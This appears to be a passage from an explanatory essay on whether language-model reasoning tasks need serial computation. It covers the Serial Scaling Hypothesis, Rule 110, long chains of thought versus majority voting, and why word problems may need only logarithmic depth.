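The results from Sprague and colleagues, the tests with natural narratives and the 72 domains of simple questions suggest that most tasks in ordinary language need few serial steps. Sanford and colleagues' guess that language mostly links words close together is consistent with this. If this is right, a large model can answer most questions about a text in a single pass, and written reasoning mainly matters for mathematics and code.

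In their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important tasks, such as reasoning, decision making and modeling dynamic systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial only if polynomial-size threshold circuits can't solve it even when their depth may grow as a power of log n. This is the stronger of the two senses of "inherently sequential", so the cups and graph connectivity both count as parallel.

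The clearest examples are simulations. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Eight rules define the system, yet it can carry out any computation, and predicting a cell's value many steps later is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also be arranged to act as a computer. Predicting the next frame of a video takes little computation if a model keeps a record of where everything is. If it loses track of an object while something hides it, it has to replay the collisions since the object was last visible.

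Liu and colleagues also cite some experimental support from four mathematics benchmarks, where one long chain of thought beat a majority vote over several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves a version of this result for a problem in which the model must decide which of two points in a network is connected to a third. If TC0 doesn't contain all of L, a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than chance on some networks, while a single long chain can always find the answer.

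The hypothesis is less convincing for mathematical word problems. Liu and colleagues treat them as circuits whose gates do arithmetic, and evaluating such circuits is P-complete in general. But a typical word problem uses most of its intermediate results only once, which makes it a nested formula, and formulas need only logarithmic depth. Long chains may also beat voting because they let a model correct its mistakes, a benefit that doesn't depend on the problem being P-complete.

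Nobody has measured how common each kind of task is. Pfau and colleagues asked how often parallel problems arise in natural language, and expected models to start using filler if such problems were common and training text taught models to solve them in parallel. Later studies sort questions by subject, which is too coarse because one document can raise both kinds. For example, finding two witness statements that contradict each other means checking pairs, which can be done in parallel. If a key was in one of five identical bags and the same statements describe thirty swaps, such as "Anna and Ben traded bags", working out who had the key at nine o'clock is the cups problem, which needs serial steps.
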